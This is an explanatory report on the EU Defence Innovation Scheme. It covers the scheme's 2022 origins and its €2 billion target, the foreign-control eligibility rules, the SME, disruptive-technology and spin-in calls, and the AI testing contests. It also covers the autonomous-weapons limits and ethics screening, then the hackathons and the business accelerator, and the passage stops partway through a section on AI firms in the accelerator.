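# The EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS)

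## 2022: why the EU created the scheme and where its €2 billion comes from

The EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS) is a set of funding calls and support services through which the European Union tries to bring start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) and civilian technology companies into defence work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, launched it in May 2022. EUDIS is part of the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027, and is not a separate fund. The Commission's Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space runs both.

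Each year the Commission draws up a work programme for the EDF, which lists topics with a budget for each, and a committee of representatives from the member states and Norway votes on it. The EU's diplomatic service and the European Defence Agency (EDA), through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, also take part. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), national experts help to write the topics, including the functional requirements, because governments and armed forces are the only buyers of the results. The cycle is long for a young company. Slides from the European Commission's *European Defence Fund Information Days* (2022) show calls opening in June 2022 and closing that November, with signed grants due by the end of 2023.

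The Commission first proposed €13 billion for the EDF, which started with about €8 billion and now has €7.3 billion. The EU moved €1.5 billion to a new defence industry programme and smaller sums to secure satellite communications, ammunition production and joint procurement, then added €1.5 billion from a platform for strategic technologies. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the law that established the fund, lists €9.453 billion, which includes the addition but not the transfers out.

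### A market with very few customers

National governments buy almost all defence equipment and control its export, so a company whose own ministry does not want its product has few other buyers. Each ministry also sets its own requirements, which splits European demand into many national markets. The European Commission's *Roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence* (2022), the plan from which EUDIS grew, argued that these conditions make it hard for industry to pay for much defence research itself. Governments were not filling the gap, as member states together spent €2.5 billion on defence innovation, or 1.2% of their defence expenditure, against a 2% target that the EDA had set some 15 years earlier.

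Small firms also face a market that a few large contractors often dominate, and the specialised SMEs that supply those contractors have limited direct access to the customer. Newcomers must meet high security standards and work through unfamiliar rules and paperwork. According to the Commission, innovative SMEs in this position struggle to raise money in Europe, which makes them more likely to turn to foreign investors or attract their attention.

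Survey data on the finance problem came in January 2024, when the Commission's defence industry department published a study of how defence SMEs had sought money in 2021 and 2022. According to CSIL, the research firm behind the study, 68% had refrained from seeking equity, meaning money from investors in return for shares, and 44% had refrained from seeking bank loans. The average for loans among EU SMEs was 6.6%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and European Investment Fund launch Defence Equity Facility*. CSIL estimates that defence SMEs and somewhat larger firms lacked about €2 billion in equity and another €1 to 2 billion in debt.

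The equity figure should be read with care, because some firms hold back from seeking equity for fear of refusal, while others do not need the money or have owners who do not want to share control. The loan figure is better evidence of a problem particular to defence, since it comes with a comparison to other SMEs. About 40% of the SMEs also said that access to finance was difficult or very difficult. The European Parliament's 2026 study *Advancing the inclusion of SMEs* still describes considerable financial, regulatory and political barriers.

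### The February 2022 roadmap

EU heads of government had asked for the roadmap in February 2021. The Commission published it on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the plan for EUDIS predates the war even though the launch does not. It contained five tools:

- Dedicated EDF actions for disruptive technologies and small innovators. The Commission pencilled in business coaching for the 2021 work programme, technology contests for 2022, and hackathons or prizes for 2023 or later.
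- An investment facility under InvestEU, the EU's investment guarantee programme. The Commission would guarantee investments that financial intermediaries made in defence SMEs, which would give those firms what it called "trusted capital" and protect them from hostile foreign takeovers.
- "CASSINI for defence", modelled on an existing EU programme for space start-ups, with matchmaking, an accelerator, mentoring and competitions.
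- An innovation incubator, whose staff would go through the results of early-stage research, flag anything with a possible security, space or defence use, and look for further funding for it.
- Support for cross-border innovation networks, which would scout for civilian technologies and have research centres and test facilities try them out for military purposes.

The last two tools dealt with an obstacle the EU had created itself. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds only work with a civilian focus, and in 2022 the European Investment Bank still had restrictions on lending to the defence sector. A university spin-off could use EU research grants to build an image-recognition system and then find no obvious grant for a military version.

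The Commission meant to share the scheme with the EDA. The Commission would use the EU budget to stimulate industry, while the EDA, through a new Defence Innovation Hub, would connect the member states' own innovation efforts and contribute its knowledge of what armed forces need. The European Commission's *Contributing to European Defence* (2022), a factsheet from the same day, presents EUDIS as a joint creation of the two. By May, the Commission was presenting EUDIS mainly through its own EDF tools and describing the EDA's hub as a close partner.

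AI came into the plan through a case study of autonomous systems, one of two defence technologies that Commission staff had picked as samples (the other was semiconductors). They paid particular attention to AI and machine learning, and found the EU behind in skills, data, hardware and testing. Their possible remedies included more available data and AI training, a link to the EU's project to design its own processors, cloud computing capacity for defence, test facilities inside the EU, and screening of foreign investment to protect existing European assets.

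The published account of this study is one paragraph long. It contains no measurements of the four gaps and no comparison with a named country, so it is more useful as a list of priorities than as evidence of how far behind Europe was. EUDIS was suited to only some of the gaps. Contests in which several teams face a common test could help with testing, and perhaps with data. The Commission relied mainly on a separate training pact with industry and universities for skills, and on the European Chips Act, which it had proposed a week before, for advanced chips.

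### The launch and the headline sum

The Commission announced EUDIS on 25 May 2022 together with the EDF's second annual work programme, worth up to €924 million (Gessant, *€924 million planned for European Defence Fund in 2022*, 2022). Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the scheme would "make Europe a defence innovation hub" (Science|Business, *Commission outlines defence R&D priorities in new €924M work programme*, 2022). NATO was preparing two similar initiatives at the time, a €1 billion innovation fund and DIANA, a programme with accelerators and test centres for start-ups working on dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

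The package combined new tools with existing EDF calls. CDE Almería's *European Defence Fund* (2022), a university documentation centre's reprint of the Commission's announcement, lists as new tools an equity facility, a contest in detecting hidden threats such as landmines, and a partnership to develop medical protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EDF's existing calls for disruptive technologies and for SMEs continued under the EUDIS name.

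The announcement also introduced the figure that has been quoted for the scheme ever since, "up to €2 billion" for defence innovation by 2027. This is an ambition rather than a sum already set aside. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on EUDIS* says the Commission aims to provide €1.46 billion from the EDF, a fifth of the €7.3 billion fund. It expects to attract another €400 to 500 million from other public and private sources, for a total of €1.86 to 1.96 billion.

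The Commission does not break down the outside money there, but the launch announcement may explain the figure. The Commission planned to put €20 million a year into the equity facility, €100 million in all, and hoped that the European Investment Fund (the EU body that invests in venture capital and similar funds) and private investors would bring the total to €500 million. The difference is €400 million, which matches the bottom of the range. If so, most of the outside money depends on investors choosing to back defence companies, which the later survey found to be difficult.

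The EDF's part is easier to trace, but only for some years. For 2022, the European Commission's *EDF 2022 Results General Factsheet* (2023) puts support for innovation and SMEs under EUDIS at €110 million, about 13% of the €832 million the EDF awarded in that round. This is close to the €119 million the calls had offered: €40 million for disruptive technologies, €54 million for SMEs and their research partners, and €25 million for the contest.

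There is no total for 2023, but *European Defence Fund*, a summary from the Flemish innovation agency VLAIO, reports a 50% increase in the open calls for SMEs and research organisations that year. The next full figure is for 2025. *Unlock New Opportunities with the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS)*, a page on a business site in the Finnish city of Oulu, puts it at €336.6 million, or 31% of that year's EDF budget. The page is a weak source for an EU budget line, but the share is consistent with the official total of €1.065 billion in the European Commission's *Strengthening European Defence Through Innovation. Launch of EDF 2025 Work Programme* (2025).

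The Commission gave EUDIS roughly €250 million, a quarter of the €1 billion in the 2026 work programme it adopted in December 2025. The Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025) describes what this covers, and its factsheet *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* gives some of the amounts: €57 million for disruptive technologies, €65 million for open SME calls, and €39 million for coaching, the equity facility, hackathons, the accelerator and matchmaking. The remaining sum of around €90 million presumably pays for the other EUDIS items, chiefly a contest for AI that helps small robots and drones build a picture of the battlefield, and two topics on adapting civilian technology, one of which concerns a turbofan engine.

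The three known years add up to about €700 million. To reach €1.46 billion, EUDIS would need about €760 million more from 2023, 2024 and 2027. That is about €250 million a year, the same as in 2026, so the target looks reachable. But these figures mix money awarded with money on offer. The EUDIS label is also broad enough to include a turbofan engine, so the total is a poor measure of how much reaches small newcomers, and an even poorer measure of how much reaches AI companies.

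### Location, foreign control and American investors

The EDF Regulation sets out who may receive the money. A company must be based and have its executive management in the EU or an associated country, and the facilities and other resources it uses for the project must also be there. The same rules apply to subcontractors with a substantial role. For most of the fund's life, Norway was the only associated country. The EU amended the law in December 2025 to add Ukraine, and Ukrainian applicants first took part in the 2026 calls, shortly before Ukraine's association agreement was due to take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026).

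The company must also not be controlled by a non-associated country, such as the United States, or by an entity from one. The European Parliament and Council define control as "the ability to exercise a decisive influence" on a company, directly or through intermediaries. The definition sets no fixed percentage. In its guidance to applicants, the European Commission says it looks at whether shareholders can influence strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan, or hiring and firing senior managers. It checks seats on decision-making bodies, special rights and options, and dependence on a foreign shareholder's money or business. It also traces ownership up to the people at the top, and asks for information on anyone who ultimately holds 5% or more of the capital or votes.

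A European company under foreign control can still receive funding if it provides guarantees approved by its host country's government. The guarantees must show that the foreign owner cannot obstruct the project or access sensitive information, and that the company keeps the results and the intellectual property. Staff need national security clearance where appropriate, and the results may not leave the EU or associated countries without the host government's approval. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, has a standard form for these guarantees, the *EDF template guarantee from the legal entity* (2021). For the EDF's predecessor programme, the Commission had proposed excluding foreign-controlled companies altogether, according to the French defence research institute IRSEM.

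If an American venture fund owns 15% of a Munich start-up that builds AI for drones, with ordinary voting rights, the start-up has to declare the stake but can probably apply like any other European firm. If the fund owns 25% and can veto the budget or the choice of chief executive, as is common in venture capital contracts, it may well have control despite being a minority shareholder. If the founders have moved the parent company to Delaware to please American investors, the Munich office is the subsidiary of an American company and will need a guarantee from the German government.

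American technology can cause problems even in a project where American money is not an issue. The Commission warned applicants that another country's export rules can "contaminate" a project's results, for example when a team builds on software or components covered by those rules. The engineers' nationality matters less. A non-European employee of a company without foreign control may work on the project from within the EU or Norway, subject to national rules on classified information.

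The rule can restrict funding for some of the firms EUDIS was meant to attract. If European finance is scarce and promising firms turn to foreign investors, as the Commission described in the roadmap, some of those firms will already have foreign investors when they apply. The equity facility could help future companies avoid this, but a start-up that has already signed with an American fund needs a guarantee or new terms with its investors. Without either, it can join a project only as an unfunded partner.

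## From 2022: research grants, open calls and contests for AI systems

Most of the EUDIS budget for 2026 goes to research and development projects. With one small exception, a company must apply for this money as part of a consortium, a group of organisations from several countries that signs one grant agreement.

How much of the bill the EU pays depends on the kind of work. For a research action, the EDF normally covers all eligible costs. A development action takes a technology further, towards a prototype or a tested product. The EDF often covers only a share of it, and the firms or their governments add the rest, which is known as co-financing. The European Commission's *European Defence Innovation Scheme* (2026), a set of slides for national officials, lays out most of the terms for 2026:

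| Call type | Who may apply | Minimum partners | Grant | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME call, research | SMEs and research organisations | 3 from 3 countries | up to €5 million | 100% |
| SME call, development | SMEs only | 3 from 3 countries | up to €6 million | 20 to 100%, by activity |
| Disruptive technology call | Companies of any size, research organisations | 2 from 2 countries | €3 million (open topic) | 20 to 100% |
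| Technological challenge | Companies of any size, research organisations | 3 from 3 countries | up to €4.6 million per team, €7 million for the organiser | 100% |
| Spin-in call | Companies of any size, research organisations | 3 from 3 countries | €15 or 20 million | 100% |
| Cascade funding | SMEs first, others only if no SME has the expertise | none | up to €60,000 | lump sum |

Large companies can therefore apply for a good part of the EUDIS budget. In the 2024 round, the SME calls received €85 million, the challenges €52 million, disruptive technologies €46 million and the one spin-in project €22 million, according to the award list in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025 establishing the list of proposals selected* (2025). The total was about €205 million, or 23% of the EDF money awarded in the round. Nearly 60% of the €205 million went through calls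 open to companies of any size. However, many of the winners were universities, institutes or small firms. Thales and Saab each led a proposal that passed the evaluation but was put on the reserve list for lack of money.

### Open calls for small firms

The two SME calls are non-thematic, so applicants choose the subject. For example, a Lithuanian start-up with software that recognises vehicles in drone footage could team up with a Dutch camera maker and a Greek university to apply for a research grant of €5 million. One of the two companies would have to lead the project, and the university could receive no more than 40% of the money, or €2 million. The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) require the work to bring the technology at least to the point where it functions in a laboratory. Proposals to adapt a civilian product not yet used in defence are welcome.

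The next step would be a development grant, for which the partners must all be SMEs. The funding rate depends on the activity. EUDIS's *SME Calls* lists basic rates of 65% for design, 20% for prototyping and 45% for testing, which bonuses can raise to 100%, 55% and 80%. If the start-up and its partners planned €2 million of design, €2 million of prototyping and €1 million of testing, they would receive €2.15 million at the basic rates and €3.9 million with every bonus. The eight development projects chosen in 2024 received a larger share of their costs than this, €42.9 million of €49.1 million, or 87%.

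The European Commission counts 48 projects from non-thematic calls in the first three rounds, from 2021 to 2023. Seven came from the 2022 SME calls, according to the Commission's *Result of the EDF 2022 Calls for Proposals* (2023), and 17 from the 2023 SME calls. The 48 may include disruptive technology projects, whose applicants can also choose their subject. The SME calls produced another 19 projects in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

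Competition for the 2026 grants is intense. By the deadline on 29 September, EUDIS had received 279 proposals for the research call, which has a budget of €35 million. If every winner asks for the full €5 million, only seven proposals can be funded, or one in 40. The development call drew 54 proposals and has a budget of about €30 million, enough for five full grants.

AI companies in these calls compete with companies from every other field of defence technology, and an Estonian airship maker leads one of the 2024 projects. One successful AI company, the German firm SE3 Labs, coordinates COP-GPT, a development project with a grant of €4.7 million towards costs of €5.2 million. In military usage, COP stands for common operational picture, the shared view of friendly and enemy positions that commanders work from. The name suggests a language model that helps to build or search that picture.

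### Disruptive technologies and the €226 million

The disruptive technology calls fund riskier ideas that could make existing military equipment obsolete. A consortium needs only two partners from two countries. The 2026 calls include a €27 million open topic for projects of 12 to 24 months and a €29 million development topic on sensors that can detect objects beyond the horizon.

Two earlier projects have a clear link to AI. NEUROQUAD, from the 2024 round, combines AI with quantum technology to monitor a pilot's mental state in real time and support decisions in the cockpit. The EDF covers the project's full cost of €3.9 million. Its coordinator is the French arm of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that works on quantum software and compressing AI models. SWARM-C3, from 2023, deals with command, control and communications for swarms of unmanned vehicles. EUDIS's *Disruptive technology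 calls* lists both beside projects on water supply for troops, laser ceramics and radar-absorbing materials, so AI projects are a minority here too.

The EU set aside €226.1 million for disruptive technologies from 2021 to 2025, according to a budget table in the European Commission's 2025 evaluation. Elsewhere in the evaluation, the Commission writes that 13 projects from the first three rounds have received "over EUR 226 million so far". This is wrong, because the evaluation also puts the total at €186 million with the 2024 budget included, and the 13 projects cannot have received more than that. Adding the €43 million for 2025 from the Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025* gives €229 million, close to the figure in the budget table.

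The 13 projects probably received around €140 million, which is the €186 million minus the €46 million awarded to nine disruptive projects in 2024. For 2025, the European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results* reports 23 projects from the disruptive and SME calls together. Sixteen came from the SME calls, so seven were presumably disruptive.

### Spin-in calls

Spin-in calls, which began in 2023, fund the transfer of results from civilian EU research to defence, one of the aims of the 2022 roadmap. The Commission chooses the topics. The two for 2026 are a new turbofan engine (€20 million) and the protection of cables and other infrastructure on the seabed (€15 million).

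Neither is an obvious opening for a small AI company. An engine project needs test rigs and manufacturing experience that few start-ups have, though a start-up might supply software to a larger partner. The 2024 topic, on electronic components, did go to a consortium led by a Greek electronics company, ISD, with a consortium led by Saab as runner-up. The ISD consortium was awarded €22.4 million for its project, ePERFECT.

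### Cascade funding: €60,000 at a time

Cascade funding is the exception to the rule that a company needs partners. A consortium that already has an EDF grant holds its own small competition and passes part of the grant to the winners. According to the European Commission's *Guidance for consortia implementing financial support to third parties* (2026), the winner has no contract with the Commission, which recovers any misspent money from the consortium. The winner must still accept audits and meet the rules on location and foreign control, although Ukrainian companies also qualify.

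The first project to try this was MaJoR, which works on the maintenance, joining and repair of structures made from several materials in aircraft, ships and land vehicles. It reserved €3.6 million of its €30 million grant for two competitions, enough for 60 awards of €60,000. The first competition closed on 25 March 2026, with up to 30 places and a budget of €1.8 million, according to the defence trade show DSEI. EU Reporter's *EDF MAJoR project launches first cascade funding call* (2026) lists AI and decision support for maintenance as one of the competition's five areas.

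A start-up with software that predicts where a repaired wing panel will crack could have applied to this competition on its own. If successful, it would get up to €60,000, six months of business support and contact with the larger companies in the consortium. The contacts are probably worth more than the money, which might pay one engineer for most of a year. The competition received more than 200 proposals, and over 70% of the eligible applicants were taking part in an EU defence programme for the first time, according to EU Reporter's *EDF's first-ever FSTP sub-call attracts strong interest from newcomers*. This is good evidence that a simpler application attracts newcomers, though the figures cover applicants, not winners.

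In 2026 the Commission made cascade funding an option for every EDF project but capped the amount at 5% of the grant. MaJoR set aside 12%. Under the new cap, a project of the same size could pass on €1.5 million, enough for 25 full awards instead of 60. Some awards are much smaller than the maximum. D-STORM, a project on cheap drone-based munitions, is offering up to €10,000 each to firms with first-hand knowledge of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. In return, the firms spend up to four weeks answering questionnaires, doing interviews and attending a workshop, according to EUDIS's *Innovation test hubs*. The competition is open until January 2027.

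### Technological challenges: a common test for AI

Technological challenges, the main EUDIS tool for AI, are funded contests in which several teams work on the same problem and take the same tests. The European Commission took the idea from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose best-known contests were desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. DARPA offered a cash prize to the winner, whereas the EDF pays the costs of every selected team, whatever its rank, as long as the team takes part in the tests and hands over its sensor data and a description of its system.

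AI needs this arrangement because a system that learns from data can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. If each company tests its own product on its own data, a buyer cannot compare the results. The Commission therefore funds a separate consortium as organiser, which keeps the test data secret until the test begins. EUDIS's *Technological Challenges* compares this to setting an exam for students. One round of testing typically takes about a year:

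1. The organiser and the teams agree on the tasks and on how to score them.
2. While the teams build their systems, the organiser prepares the test data and labels it with the correct answers.
3. All teams receive the data at the same time and run their systems on it.
4. The organiser scores the outputs, releases the data for analysis and holds a workshop on the results.

The organiser then repeats the exercise, usually over four or five years, under conditions similar enough to show whether the systems have improved. Robots and drones also go through field tests, where their sensors record new data that the organiser can use in the next round of data tests.

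The first contest, from the 2022 calls, is about finding landmines and improvised explosive devices. The European Commission (2023) named HiTDOC as the organiser and AIDEDex, CONVOY, DeterMine and TICHE as the teams. The teams combine several kinds of sensor with ground robots and drones. Scoring must consider false alarms as well as finds, because a detector could find every mine by reacting to every object. The contest began in December 2023 and should last four years. In its June 2025 evaluation, the Commission thought it too early for definitive conclusions and gave no scores for the teams.

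The second contest deals with human language technologies, software that processes speech and text. ARCHER organises it, and the three teams are AtLaS, LINGUARISE-DC and NEMO. Some tasks in this field have well-established measures. Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The evaluation contains no results from this contest either, so it still provides no public evidence that the common tests have improved European systems.

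In 2024 the Commission funded two contests at once, on drone navigation and on the analysis of satellite images. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre received €17 million, a third of the total, to organise both. The seven teams received just under €5 million each. Their coordinators include the University of Würzburg, Belgium's Royal Military Academy, the large Spanish aerospace company GMV, and smaller technology firms such as iKnowHow in Greece and E4 Computer Engineering in Italy. None is a well-known AI start-up. LiveEO, a Berlin start-up that analyses satellite images for railways and power companies, is the kind of civilian AI company EUDIS is meant to attract. Its team met the criteria but was placed on the reserve list because the budget was too small.

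The 2025 contest, worth nearly €27 million, is for systems that converse with a user and keep the user's data private. The call text, reposted as FASI's *Privacy-preserving human-AI dialogue systems* (2025), says that no established measure of performance exists for such systems. The organiser therefore has to develop its own test before it can compare the teams. The call text also says that these systems present false information as fact, which is dangerous when an officer relies on them for intelligence or planning.

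### The 2026 contest on drone swarms

Teams in the latest contest have to use swarms of small robots and drones to tell soldiers what is around them. Applications closed in September 2026. The budget for the teams is €23 million, enough for five at the maximum of €4.6 million each. The organiser gets €7 million and has to plan for at least four teams.

A team's drones and ground robots have to spread out over an area, divide the search and combine what their cameras, radar and microphones pick up. AI software then identifies possible threats, ranks them for a human operator and may suggest a plan for the operator to approve. The system has to work with and without satellite navigation, and the computing should be shared across the swarm so that cheap drones can work alongside more powerful ones. Resistance to jamming is optional, which is surprising given how common jamming is in Ukraine.

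The European Commission also requires two people to label part of the test data independently, and the organiser must check how often they agree. If two experts cannot agree whether a shape under a tree is a vehicle, a system whose answer is marked wrong may not deserve a lower score. The organiser must also estimate whether differences between results are statistically significant, because with four or five teams and a limited number of field tests, a small lead could easily be due to chance.

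The contests are a modest part of the EDF's spending on AI. In the 2024 round, a single project outside EUDIS, AI-WASP, received €44.9 million, nearly as much as all nine of that year's contest projects combined. The project, led by the Finnish company Patria, was funded to develop AI-based radio and radar equipment.

### Autonomous weapons and the ethics check

Software that finds and ranks threats can also help choose targets. The EDF Regulation limits this use in all EDF projects, including those under EUDIS. The fund may not support products that international law prohibits. In particular, it may not support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over target selection and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. It may still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

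The exclusion is narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons. It does not cover a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself, because the gun's targets are not people. A munition that finds its own target can also qualify if an operator has a real chance to approve or stop the strike. The swarm contest is well within the rules, since its systems detect threats and leave decisions to an operator. Loitering munitions such as those in D-STORM are closer to being excluded, and whether they qualify depends largely on what counts as meaningful control, which the Regulation does not define. An operator who has two seconds to reject a target chosen by software has some possibility of control, but many people would not call it meaningful.

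Two peace groups, the Transnational Institute and the European Network Against Arms Trade, argued in *Fanning the Flames* (2022) that EU subsidies were feeding an arms race, and that the ethics checks in the EDF's predecessor programmes relied largely on applicants' own accounts of their projects. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for broader rules than the EDF's, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limits on all others, including where and for how long they operate.

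To address such concerns, the Commission relies on the legal exclusion and on an ethics procedure that starts before it signs a grant. Applicants complete a self-assessment, and Commission staff do a first check. If an ethics issue emerges at either step and the proposal is in line for funding or on the reserve list, it goes to screening. Proposals with serious or complex issues then go to a full assessment. According to the European Commission, 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls went to screening, and six of those went to a full assessment.

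The objection about self-assessment is therefore only partly right for the EDF, because staff can flag a project whose applicants reported nothing. Screening is also fairly common, given that the three rounds produced 162 funded projects. But only 4% of the screened proposals received a full assessment, and the Commission's figures do not include the outcomes. Few projects may have come close to the limits of what is acceptable, or the threshold for a full assessment may have been too high. Publishing the reasons for the six assessments, and any changes the Commission required, would help show which explanation is right.

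## From 2024: hackathons, the business accelerator and private investment

EUDIS also runs hackathons, a business accelerator and a matchmaking service, and invests in private investment funds. A single team or company can apply for most of this support without partners abroad, and help comes within months. Applications for the accelerator's second cohort closed on 25 January 2026, and the chosen companies started at the end of March. By comparison, applicants for EDF grants in 2022 waited about 13 months.

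The sums are much smaller, however. A company in the accelerator can now get a €120,000 voucher, while three partners that split a €5 million SME research grant evenly would get almost €1.7 million each.

### Hackathons

A EUDIS hackathon is a weekend contest in which people form teams and build a first version of a solution to a military problem. It takes place at the same time at sites in six to eight countries. The 2025 editions were open to adults from the EU, Norway and Ukraine, and a team could include students, researchers, entrepreneurs, soldiers and employees of large companies. The Commission sets the problems together with national governments and the EDA. Mentors from the armed forces, industry and finance advise the teams, and on the last day a jury at each site chooses a winner. According to EUDIS, the teams own what they make.

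Universities, technology parks and innovation agencies host the hackathons locally. For the October 2026 edition, the Commission offered each of the eight hosts €60,000, or €480,000 in total, according to the European Commission's *The 5th edition of the EUDIS Defence Hackathon is here* (2026). Hosts can add their own prizes, which in May 2025 included cash and a trip to Ukraine to test a team's design.

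Since 2025, all eight local winners have received two months of mentoring. The first group had four six-hour workshops and more than 35 hours with mentors, according to the European Commission's *Bringing bold ideas to the frontline* (2025). The teams then presented to a jury of Commission staff, investors and innovation experts, who scored them on progress, relevance, team and innovativeness. The top three usually get an invitation to present at a large defence or start-up event. The Commission also lists a monetary prize for 2026, but winning does not bring a contract with a ministry.

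| Dates | Theme | Sites | Participants | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May to 2 June 2024 | Digital in defence | 6 | 275 | 70 |
| 9 to 11 May 2025 | Rapid solutions for the Ukrainian battlefield | 8 | 478 | 119 |
| 17 to 19 October 2025 | Technologies for space and defence | 8 | 471 | 129 |
| 26 to 28 March 2026 | Defending airspace | 8 | about 580 | about 180 |
| 15 to 17 October 2026 | Autonomy on the battlefield | 8 | 558 | 148 |

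The March 2026 figures in the table are estimates. We subtracted the totals for the first three editions from the Commission's totals after four, which were over 1,800 participants and more than 500 solutions. The October 2026 results come from *UE a desemnat 8 câștigători ai unui concurs de tehnologii militare* (Grosereanu, 2026).

Participation has doubled since 2024, partly because there are more sites. The average site also grew, from 46 participants in the first edition to 70 in the fifth. Figures for individual sites are less reliable. For October 2025, start-up.ro's *An autonomous interceptor that detects and neutralises enemy drones* gives 130 participants in Romania, 119 in Germany and 110 each in the Netherlands and Portugal. Those four figures add up to 469, almost the Commission's total for all eight sites, so the local figures probably include people who registered but did not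 attend.

The sites also differ in what teams can do there. In March 2026 the Czech site had a prototyping workshop, about fifty mentors and a test area of about 300 square kilometres where teams could fly drones and collect data. Sixteen of the 21 registered teams presented on the last day, according to the University of Defence's *EUDIS Defence Hackathon Delivered Promising Projects*. The winner, MALNUS, designed a cheap, partly 3D-printed solid-fuel rocket that intercepts drones without a radio link.

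In the Czech contest, a drone developed by students at the host university reached 313 km/h. They had been working on it long before the weekend and, as students at a military university, were not new to defence. The Commission does not publish how many participants had worked in defence before, so the totals in the table are a poor guide to how many people the hackathons have brought into the field.

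### Winning projects that use AI

About half of the eight local winners in May 2025 seem to rely on AI. AEREUS, a German team that reached the top three, turns drone footage into a 3D model of an area in real time, so that a unit can study the ground before moving into it. The Czech winner, Aegis Medic, uses a small language model that works offline to give guidance on emergency care. A medic could use it where jamming has cut the connection, but would need to know when the model is wrong. A plausible but wrong drug dose could kill a patient, and a weekend hackathon is too short to test for such errors.

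In October 2026 the Commission asked for systems that navigate without satellite signals and for swarms that complete a mission with little human control. The request for swarms is close to the subject of the 2026 technological challenge. Axioniq, the winner in Cyprus, proposed a system in which one drone spots a possible threat and others then track it from several angles. The system can send another drone to intercept the target, while a human operator keeps control of critical decisions. According to Grosereanu, the team combines commercially available parts with computer vision and coordination software, and the system could also help in search and rescue.

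The Irish winner, UCD UAV, proposed a network of drones that use microphones to detect activity on the ground. The Austrian winner, Irnas Technologies, combines data from several sensors to limit the errors that build up when a vehicle navigates without satellites. The October 2025 winners competed in a final in January 2026, so on the same schedule the final for the 2026 winners would take place in early 2027.

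Teams have tended to work on drones even when the theme was something else. The October 2025 edition was about space, with challenges on protecting satellites, using space for defence, and "sovereign aerospace", which included drones and countermeasures. Seven of the eight local winners chose the aerospace challenge. A drone is much easier to build or simulate in a weekend than anything involving satellites, and the war in Ukraine has made the need for drones obvious.

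### What became of the first winners

The Commission has said that all the top winning teams of the first edition founded companies. The top three in 2024 were EUnify from Belgium, Aquahub from Poland and Superlabs from Greece. At the time, these teams were entitled to six months of mentoring and the three runners-up to two months, according to the European Commission's *EUDIS Hackathon Sparks Innovation in Europe’s Defence Sector* (2024).

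The evidence is best for EUnify, which combines reports from citizens with sensor data to show what is happening in a crisis. Team member Dieter Lambrecht said the mentoring had helped with founding a defence start-up. A company named EUnify BV entered the accelerator's third cohort in September 2026. It seems very likely to be the same firm, which would mean it took 27 months to get from the hackathon to the accelerator.

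Aquahub, which designed a docking station for drones that patrol undersea infrastructure, presented its work at a technology summit in Warsaw in October 2024. The European Commission's *EUDIS Hackathon 2024 Winning Teams to Showcase Cutting-Edge Innovations* (2024) calls Aquahub and EUnify start-ups, but that can mean a project without a registered company. The Commission's account of the summit calls them "the two winning teams" and does not mention Superlabs, whose project was to identify terrorist threats online.

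There is good evidence for one company, weaker evidence for a second and none here for the third. The Commission may know of registrations it has not publicised. Registering a company is cheap, so a better test would be whether any of the three has sold something to an armed force or raised money from investors.

### How the accelerator works

The EUDIS Business Accelerator is an eight-month programme for companies that already have a product or are close to one. It is open to start-ups and scale-ups (young companies that are growing quickly) from the EU and Norway. Starburst, a firm that specialises in aerospace and defence start-ups, leads the consortium that runs it for the Commission. The consortium also includes Civitta, IGNITY and the Finnish research centre VTT. Most of the published information on the cohorts comes from Starburst, which has an interest in presenting the programme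 as a success.

A company applies under one of six technology themes, such as protection against drones and other cheap mass-produced threats. If it gets one of the 20 places, it agrees on objectives for the eight months and works with coaches, who explain how ministries buy equipment and help it prepare for investors. Its staff travel to five bootcamps across Europe, where they meet military users, large contractors and investors. They can also try out the company's product at test facilities. At the end, the company presents its progress to military users from the member states at a technology event or defence exhibition.

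For a civilian AI company, the meetings and tests may be more useful than the coaching. A start-up whose software inspects factory parts could learn from one conversation with an army engineer that the system must run without a cloud connection, or that the army already has something similar. Without that conversation, it might spend a year developing the wrong product.

The voucher was worth €65,000 in the first cohort and has been worth €120,000 since the second. The Commission pays it according to progress towards the agreed objectives (European Commission, *New EUDIS Defence Business Accelerator Call*, 2026). According to EUDIS, the three best companies in a cohort receive a further €50,000, and the Commission takes no shares or intellectual property in return. The basic vouchers for both 2026 cohorts cost up to €4.8 million, about 2% of that year's EUDIS budget.

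| Cohort | Start | Applications | Acceptance rate | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | over 400 | under 5% | €65,000 |
| 2 | March 2026 | over 450 | under 4.5% | €120,000 |
| 3 | September 2026 | 499 | 4.0% | €120,000 |

Starburst's *EUDIS Business Accelerator* gives the count for the second cohort, and its *Unveiling of the 20 companies selected for the third cohort* gives the count for the third. Interest is clearly strong, though the larger voucher may explain some of the growth, and companies that failed the first time may have applied again. A place is still somewhat easier to get than a 2026 SME research grant.

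The first 20 companies came from 11 countries. Germany had five and France four, while Italy and Poland had none. With so few places, this could be due to chance, and the programme aims to find good companies rather than spread places evenly.

### How many of the companies are AI firms?

The first cohort is the easiest to check, because Starburst's *EUDIS Business Accelerator Announces 1st Cohort* (2025) describes each company's product in one line. By a strict count, three companies (15% of the cohort) have descriptions that mention AI: Ascent Lumina, SE3 Labs and X Reality Factory.

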